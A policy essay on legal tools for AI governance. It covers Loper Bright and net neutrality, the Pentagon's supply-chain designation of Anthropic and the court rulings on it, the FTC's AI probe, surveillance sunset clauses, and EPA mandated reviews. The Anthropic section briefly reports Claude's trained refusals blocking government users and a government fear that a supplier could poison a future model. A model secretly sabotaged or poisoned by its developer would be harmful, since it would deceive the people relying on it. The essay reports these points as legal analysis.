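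The FCC had restored the telecommunications label two months earlier. The Sixth Circuit suspended the order that August and struck it down the following January, as Brown, Augustino and Mercer (2025) recount in *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules*. The court reasoned that a broadband provider offers customers at least the capability to retrieve information, even when other companies create and store it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the court reached a similar conclusion about broadband on mobile phones. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* quotes the judges' remark that *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations".

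The judges also had to decide whether *Brand X* bound them, because *Loper Bright* left in place earlier rulings that had upheld specific agency actions. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that the judges treated the 2024 order as a different action from the 2002 decision, so they could interpret the statute afresh.

The ruling made the law more stable, but if the judges chose the wrong category, the FCC can no longer correct it; only Congress or the Supreme Court can. The ruling also affected privacy. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) argues that the order the court struck down would probably have stopped internet providers from selling customers' location data without consent. State net neutrality laws, including those of California and Washington, still apply, according to the law firm Perkins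 Coie, so companies face different rules in different states even though the federal dispute is over.

### What it means for a federal AI law

Suppose Congress puts duties on developers of "frontier models" but never defines the term. Under *Chevron*, an agency could have chosen a definition and a later administration could have changed it. Now a court would look for the best reading of the words as Congress enacted them. That works for a term with a settled meaning, but the most advanced models change every few months, and judges have no staff to assess them.

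Congress can avoid the problem by expressly directing an agency to define the term by regulation. *Loper Bright* still allows agencies to update definitions under such a delegation. A court then reviews only whether the agency stayed within its delegated power and gave good reasons, the kind of review that *State Farm* and *Fox* describe. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" also give an agency some room. Since 2022, however, the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and a rule covering the largest AI companies might well count as one.

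An express power to change a threshold brings back some of the instability, because a new administration can use it to move the threshold in the opposite direction, though only through full rulemaking. Congress could limit these reversals further by stating what the threshold should track. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts reviewing state agencies, so it is little help in predicting how a California court would read SB 53.

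### Two statutes against sabotage

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" under either of two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | January 2011 | December 2018 |
| What it protects | The military's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
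| How | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none, but Congress must receive the reasons | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

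Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry would let hostile parties slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The department's 2012 instructions said the danger came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which followed a 2017 order for agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

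Officials had hardly used either law. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) found one publicly reported case before Anthropic's, from September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), which temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March 2026, said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

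### How a contract dispute became a security risk

The same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

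That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

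Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

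### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove it would have acted the same way without those statements, and it could not. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the things that had raised the risk. The restrictions had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security problem.

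Lin also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. She read the statute as covering hidden acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, because the company has no access to models once the military has deployed them. The government still feared that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

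The department had also skipped safeguards. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any milder measure, although the statute requires it. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

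### The appeals court's answer

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1.

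Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), started from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these refusals had already stopped government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

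The legal question was whether that amounts to a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so it did not matter that the majority accepted Anthropic's intentions as noble.

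Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the rest of the majority's reasoning. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". It also found that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to checking each contractor's use of Claude, and that any error in failing to warn Anthropic beforehand was harmless because the company had since put its case to the department and lost. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

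Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and she thought it should be read in light of those terms. On her reading, the law covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, so it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

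The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But "any person" specifies who can pose a risk without specifying what that person has to do. The dictionary meanings are also broad enough to cover a photocopier that won't copy banknotes, because its maker controls its operation so as to decline a function. The law also requires that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work. Those conditions could keep such cases out, but the majority was deferential on them too.

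*Loper Bright* did not prevent this rereading. The majority interpreted the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, and deferred to the department on how serious the risk was. Taking interpretation away from agencies limits how often a statute's meaning can change, but judges can still adopt a broad reading that suits the officials in the case.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when congressional records show which threats Congress had in mind.

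The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has overturned panels that sided with the executive. Until the court decides, the section 4713 designation stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the one under section 3252. The government argued in September that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Using both statutes gave the government a second chance to defend largely the same decision.

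### Consumer protection and AI safety incidents

Congress has passed no law on AI safety incidents, so the FTC is relying on its 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In mid-October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on 26 October that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has applied this ban to new technology before. In 2015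 an appeals court let it pursue the hotel company Wyndham for failing to protect guests' card details from hackers.

### New facts or a new purpose?

Most old laws would be useless against new technology if agencies could never reread them. The Wyndham case shows a harmless kind of rereading. Congress wanted to protect customers from businesses that injure them in ways they cannot avoid, and careless handling of card data was a new way of doing that. Expanding a law's scope in this way is legitimate because the legislature has already decided that the harm deserves the response. Officials who want to use a law to pursue a different goal should ask the legislature first, because nobody with the authority to choose that goal has chosen it.

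The trouble with this test is that people can describe a law's purpose narrowly or broadly. The supply-chain statutes could be said to protect the military from foreign agents who tamper with equipment, or from unreliable suppliers in general. The broader description easily covers Anthropic. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, makes the practical case for it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses of it. An army that plans around Claude does need to know whether the next version will refuse an order.

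Three questions make the choice between a narrow and a broad purpose less arbitrary.

| | FCC and broadband | Pentagon and Anthropic | FTC and AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the legislature have this kind of harm in mind? | Yes, a carrier's control over what customers send and receive | Doubtful, since both laws start from sabotage | Yes, if companies misled or injured customers |
| Do the law's procedures suit the new target? | Only after the FCC waived many of them | Poorly | Yes |
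| Did officials have a more suitable power? | No, a court had just ruled out the alternative | Yes, they could stop buying Claude | No |

The question about procedures is the most useful, because legislators design safeguards for the targets they expect. Section 3252 omits the usual protections for a contractor facing exclusion. Lin suggested that this was because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without a right to due process. If officials use such a law against a domestic company, the company loses protections that Congress gave domestic companies elsewhere.

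On this evidence, the designation used the supply-chain laws for a new purpose, to win a contract negotiation. Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic if it signed by a deadline, but signing would not make a company that might secretly sabotage military software any safer. The government can argue that the risk was the restrictions, which signing would have removed, but it told Lin's court that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. The department's concern about subcontractors is more serious, because ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from other companies' products. But Michael never mentioned that concern in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

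The FCC passes the test, but its example shows that passing is not enough. Both of its readings apply the 1996 definitions to a kind of internet service that hardly existed when Congress wrote them. The agency also published proposals, took comments and defended its reasons in court, which is far more than the public gets when officials reread a surveillance law in secret. But the FCC had no prospect of keeping to one reading. The label was likely to change with the next president, so neither internet companies nor their customers could plan around it.

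For the FTC, the result depends on how it uses the documents. If a company advertised safeguards that it knew were failing, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case, like one about a faulty car. The injury to consumers is less clear when an unreleased model breaks into another company's servers, and a case on those facts alone would turn a consumer law into a general power to supervise AI laboratories. Congress gave the FTC its power over deception to protect customers from businesses. The FTC's proposal of July 2026 departs even further from that purpose, because it would shield businesses from state AI laws such as Colorado's by using the ban on deception to override them.

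## Sunset clauses and the renewal of US surveillance powers

In May 2006, a court that meets in secret accepted a new reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act that let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the phone records of most Americans. The FCC published each new reading of its statute, so opponents could sue, but most people learned of this one only seven years later. Section 215 had a sunset clause, and Congress renewed the section four times between the secret ruling and its disclosure.

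Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers the messages of foreigners abroad, has also had an end date since Congress created it in 2008. Congress has extended the two powers sixteen times in all, and only four of those extensions changed what the government could do. Both powers have now expired, although Congress never voted to end either.

### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

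Before 2001, FISA let investigators demand records only from carriers, hotels, storage companies and car rental firms. They needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and removed the requirement for such facts (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September and set it to expire after four years.

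| Congress acted | New end date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 | Created the power |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | Nothing |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | Nothing |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Records had to be "relevant" to an investigation |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | Nothing |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | Nothing |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | Nothing |
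| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | Nothing |
| June 2015, after a one-day lapse | 15 December 2019 | Ended bulk collection |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Nothing |

Congress meant the relevance test of March 2006 as a safeguard. Two months later, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the phone records programme under Section 215. The government had argued that everyone's call records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts could find those only by searching the whole collection, a reading of "relevant" that excludes almost nothing.

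Congress could not test this argument in the renewals of 2009 to 2011, because most of the people debating them had never heard it. The government prepared classified papers on the programme for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass them on to other members. Congress had ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the use of Section 215, but the public versions of the audits left the programme out. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the programme became public, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

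*The Guardian* revealed the programme on 5 June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The board later concluded that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation under Section 215", as quoted by Just Security. It also found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. None of the four sunset deadlines between the 2006 ruling and the leak had led to that finding.

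The deadline mattered a great deal once people knew what they were renewing. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first article, the House voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to stop funding bulk collection. The programme's supporters only had to block change, because it would continue if Congress did nothing. By 2015 they needed Congress to act, because Section 215 was about to expire. Senate leaders wanted to extend it unchanged but could not find the votes, especially after an appeals court ruled in May that the programme went beyond the statute. The power expired on 1 June, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day.

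Under that act, the government had to start from a specific term, such as a phone number, that it reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. With the court's approval, it could get records of calls up to two steps away from that number, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This change is the strongest case for a sunset clause in the history of the two powers, but it depended on a leak that the clause did not cause.

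Congress had better evidence before the next deadline. The NSA had shut down the replacement programme by early 2019, after technical faults caused it to collect records it had no right to hold. The board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Congress still used a stopgap spending law to extend Section 215 unchanged for three months.

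The House passed a longer renewal in March 2020, and the Senate passed an amended version in May. Holland & Knight's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020) described the amended bill's prospects in the House as unclear, and House leaders dropped the vote after President Trump threatened a veto. Section 215 had already expired on 15 March. Investigators can still use it for investigations that began before that date, but in newer ones they can again request records only from the four kinds of business. The lapse therefore also restricted the FBI's ordinary requests for a single suspect's records, which had been much less controversial than bulk collection.

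### Section 702 and the searches of Americans' messages

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time and does not rule on each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search that material for an American's name without a warrant. These searches have been the main dispute at recent renewals.

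| Congress acted | New end date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Created the power |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | Nothing |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | Nothing |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Rules for searches, and a limit on collecting messages that only mention a target |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Nothing |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Stricter rules for FBI searches, and several new powers |
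| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Nothing |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Nothing, but senators asked for a secret ruling to be published |

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes renewals as the usual way Congress has changed the statute. Without a deadline, some of the limits enacted in 2018 and 2024 might never have reached a vote.

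The 2024 renewal restricted the surveillance powers in some ways and expanded them in others. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching the collected data for an American, except in emergencies, and must write down the facts that justify the search. Congress also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, which the 2018 renewal had let the government resume after notifying Congress. But the 2024 renewal also let the government collect intelligence on drug trafficking and search the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States.

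It also widened the range of companies that must assist, to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from a few places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than fifty reforms in the act that protect civil liberties or improve compliance. Both accounts are accurate, and members who wanted the new limits had to accept the new powers because the House voted on them as a package. Before the final vote, an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

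The number of FBI searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. About half of the fall came before the 2024 act. The approaching deadline may have contributed, since the FBI was tightening its own rules while its officials argued for renewal. Public criticism and rulings by the surveillance court also put pressure on the bureau. Goitein warns that the FBI has not tracked all of its searches, so the real numbers may be much higher.

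### The lapse of June 2026

President Trump wanted Congress to renew Section 702 for 18 months without changes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had backed him. In an overnight session a few days before the 20 April 2026 deadline, House leaders instead proposed a five-year renewal with revisions, then went back to the 18-month version. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block it. PBS (2026) reports that the House then agreed to a ten-day extension by voice vote.

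On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties for abuse and a new requirement for written statements from the FBI, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate refused to take it up and chose a 45-day extension. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, allowed the extension in exchange for a promise to release a secret surveillance court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

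Wyden had used the deadline to demand evidence, which is how a sunset clause is supposed to work. But the deal led only to a letter in which two senators asked the administration to publish the opinion. Seven weeks later, the administration had apparently still not published it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). By then Wyden had given up his leverage, because the extension had passed.

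Two disputes then prevented another renewal before 12 June. Trump had tied Section 702 to a voting bill that he could not get through Congress, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to extend the power after he chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The voting bill had nothing to do with surveillance, but the appointment was relevant because a spying power is more dangerous under an official whom Congress doesn't trust.

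The lapse repealed Section 702 automatically, but collection has continued because FISA keeps any existing court authorisation in force until it expires. The court had approved a new one-year authorisation in March, weeks before the original deadline, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies could try to refuse, but advocates on all sides expect such challenges to fail, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Once the authorisation expires, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be impossible for most current targets.

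This transition rule prevents a sudden loss of intelligence, which matters because the government attributes over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to Section 702. It also weakens the deadline, because an agency that renews its court authorisation shortly before the statute expires gains most of another year to ask Congress for an extension.

Supporters are using that time to seek a renewal before a new Congress, with more critics of the programme, meets in January 2027. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees support the effort, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some members want to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that doing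 so without adequate debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". The departing Congress is entitled to renew the power, but a clause meant to make legislators reconsider it would do little good if they had to accept or reject the renewal together with the whole defence bill.

### Evidence from agencies and taxes

American states have used sunset clauses far more widely than Congress has. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies and licensing boards would close on a set date unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that 36 states had passed such laws by 1981 and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas, which has kept one of the most active systems, has abolished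 about 40 agencies and merged about 50 since 1977.

Occupational licensing is a common target of these reviews. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, and some of those states later brought the licence back. Members of an occupation usually organise to defend their licence, while the customers who might pay less without it rarely turn up at a hearing.

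These counts do not prove that the reviews failed. A review can improve an agency without closing it, and many agencies survive because they do useful work. Neither study compares similar agencies with and without an end date, so neither can show how much the deadline itself achieved.

Ending a regulation through a sunset process can also be a mistake. Colorado ended the licensing of funeral directors this way in the early 1980s. The state restored it in 2024, after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral business.

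Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are better on balance. Jacob Gersen defends them in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), mainly for new risks that legislators do not yet understand. If Congress has to vote again after a few years, it can use what it has learned, and a mistaken law will not last merely because nobody repeals it. An end date also gives Congress more power over the executive, which has to ask for renewal. His argument is theoretical, and it assumes that useful information will reach legislators before they vote, which did not happen with Section 215.

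Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, is more sceptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) she argues that legislators put end dates on tax breaks to hide their long-term cost in official budget estimates, and that each renewal gives them another chance to collect campaign contributions from whoever benefits. For example, Congress created the research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it 16 times, let it lapse for a year in the 1990s and made it permanent in 2015. Until then, companies had to keep lobbying for it and could not rely on it when planning research that takes a decade.

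In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás compares American, German and Dutch practice and argues that sunset clauses suit fast-moving technology, but only if legislators decide in advance what they want to learn and evaluate the law before it ends. The history of Section 215 supports that condition. Emily Berman similarly found in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that end dates alone had seldom made Congress look seriously at how the government was using its counterterrorism powers.

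### How an end date helps or hurts

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to assemble a majority to keep it in force. Normally they need only stop a repeal, which is easy in a system with two chambers and a presidential veto. This explains why Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 after refusing to do so in 2013. The deadline also gives officials a reason to publish figures and correct abuses before they ask for a renewal.

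The same reversal lets anyone who can delay a bill bargain over something else, even though the deadline is meant to make legislators examine the law. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would keep several agencies alive, including the board that licenses doctors. He wanted to force a special session on which toilets transgender people could use. Trump similarly used the Section 702 deadline to promote a voting bill.

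Most of the sixteen surveillance extensions show a milder form of the problem. When time ran short, members who could not agree on reform usually postponed the argument by agreeing on a new date. Twelve of the extensions changed only the date. We cannot infer from those twelve votes that Congress found the law satisfactory, or from the two lapses that it judged the powers useless.

### Sunsets in AI rules

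Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, proposed in 2012 that every new technology rule expire after 18 months to two years, about the time computer chips then took to double in power. That would limit how long an outdated definition could stay in force. But an AI law this short-lived might expire before companies had filed enough reports to be useful, and regulators and companies would spend much of the period arguing about renewal.

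Utah put a sunset clause in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024 and required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The act was due to expire after one year. In March 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties, mostly to cases where a customer asks or where the conversation involves sensitive data or important advice. The deadline led to a quick revision, but ten months of enforcement was too short to produce much evidence.

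A sunset suits some parts of an AI law better than others. Colorado's grace period for correcting violations is a reasonable candidate because it makes sense only while companies are learning the rules. A duty to report incidents is a poor candidate because legislators would need the reports to decide whether to renew the law's other provisions.

### The moratorium on state laws

Opponents of AI regulation have also used end dates, to limit how long a proposed ban on regulation would last. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters of the ban said that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national set.

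The Senate's version instead tied the pause to federal money for broadband. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

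The idea came back within months. In September 2025, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill with a five-year moratorium, and Trump's December order also asked Congress for a preemption law.

An end date makes preemption easier to accept, but five years is a long time in AI. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^22 by the end. The rate may well slow, but even at half that pace the models would be very different from those Congress had in mind when it stopped the states from acting.

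### Why the default outcome matters

Suppose Congress passes two laws that take effect in January 2027 and expire in January 2032. One requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and the other stops states from enforcing their own AI laws. Suppose also that Congress has a 30% chance of agreeing on either subject before the deadline.

| | Duty to report incidents | Ban on enforcing state AI laws |
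|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | Companies can stop reporting | States can enforce their laws again |
| Chance of this | 70% | 70% |
| Who benefits from deadlock | Companies that dislike the duty | Supporters of state regulation |
| What Congress has learned by 2032 | Five years of incident reports | Little about how state rules would have worked |

Without end dates, the same deadlock would leave both laws in force. Adding a sunset weakens regulation in one case and restores it in the other, so someone can support or oppose sunset clauses in general without taking a position on how strictly to regulate AI.

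The ban would probably have a better chance of renewal than the reporting duty. AI companies would have a strong interest in extending the ban and the money to lobby for it, whereas the people whom incident reports protect are scattered and mostly unaware of the reports. Surveillance officials were in a similar position to the companies, and they won sixteen extensions before the two final lapses. Congress could keep a five-year ban in force much longer through short extensions in spending bills, but let a five-year reporting duty expire at its first deadline.

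The ban would also leave less evidence for deciding what should follow it. States could still pass AI laws under the 2025 House text, but could not enforce them, so nobody would find out which ones worked. In 2032, companies could tell Congress that five years without state regulation had done no harm, and that claim would be hard to check without a duty to report incidents.

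## Reviews required by law

A mandated review usually puts less pressure on the government to act than a sunset clause does, because the rule stays in place even if nobody finishes the review. Two American laws have required regular reviews for decades, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years, and an old limit applies until the EPA replaces it. Under copyright law, exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks end after three years unless officials grant them again.

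### How EPA reviews an air quality standard

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that Congress added the review duty in 1977, as a last-minute detail while the House and Senate were reconciling their bills. The first reviews were due by the end of 1980. The act also requires each limit to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets a limit. Legislators have seldom stated as clearly what a compute threshold should track.

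A review has five main steps:

1. EPA scientists summarise the research on how the pollutant affects people.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of seven outside experts, checks the summary.
3. EPA's policy staff set out which limits the evidence could support, and the committee comments on those too.
4. The head of EPA proposes to keep or change the limit, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.
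5. After public comment, EPA makes a final decision, which opponents can challenge in court.

The committee's advice narrows the range of limits from which EPA chooses. In the latest review of fine particles, or soot, all its members thought the existing limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre was too weak. A majority favoured a limit between 8 and 10 and a minority favoured one between 10 and 11, according to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, and EPA chose 9.

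### Late reviews and the lawsuits behind them

The table lists EPA's decisions on particles and ozone since 1990. Particle limits are in micrograms per cubic metre, and ozone limits are in parts per million.

| Final decision | Pollutant | Result | Years since the last decision | Did a court set the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Ozone | Kept at 0.12 | 14 | Yes |
| July 1997 | Particles | First limits on fine particles, with a yearly average of 15 | 10 | Yes |
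| July 1997 | Ozone | 0.08, averaged over eight hours instead of one | 4 | No |
| September 2006 | Particles | Yearly limit kept, daily limit cut from 65 to 35 | 9 | Yes |
| March 2008 | Ozone | Cut to 0.075 | 11 | Yes |
| December 2012 | Particles | Yearly limit cut to 12 | 6 | Yes |
| October 2015 | Ozone | Cut to 0.070 | 8 | Yes |
| December 2020 | Both | Kept | 8 and 5 | No |
| February 2024 | Particles | Yearly limit cut to 9 | 3 | No |

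Up to 2020, EPA took a little over eight years on average between decisions on each pollutant. Courts set the date for six of the first seven decisions in the table. They could because the Clean Air Act lets anyone sue EPA for missing a fixed deadline. The American Lung Association, a health charity, brought the suits that led to the decisions of 1993, 2006 and 2008 and the 1997 decision on particles.

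EPA also can't satisfy the act by studying a pollutant indefinitely. In a 1989 case about sulphur dioxide, a federal appeals court held that judges can order EPA to decide whether to revise a standard, but can't tell it what to decide.

Without a lawsuit, an existing rule can stay in place for decades. EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it for thirty years, although the act required a review every five. An environmental group in Missouri, where a lead smelter was still running, sued in 2004 and won a court deadline for the review. In 2008 EPA cut the limit to a tenth of the old one.

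The reviews have improved accuracy in ways that updating a number could not. EPA at first measured all airborne dust. Studies then linked the harm mainly to smaller particles, so EPA narrowed the standard to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added limits for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without the required reviews. Congress helped by giving EPA more money for particle research than the agency requested. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, guided a ten-year research programme on the questions EPA would have to answer in the next reviews.

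### What changes with the president

Decisions that follow a required review are still political. In 2008 EPA set the ozone limit at 0.075 parts per million, above the 0.060 to 0.070 that its advisory committee had recommended. The Obama administration drafted a stricter limit, but in September 2011, when it was nearly ready, the president asked EPA to withdraw it. He wanted to reduce the burden on business, and he gave the next scheduled review, due in 2013, as another reason to wait. EPA did not finish that review until 2015.

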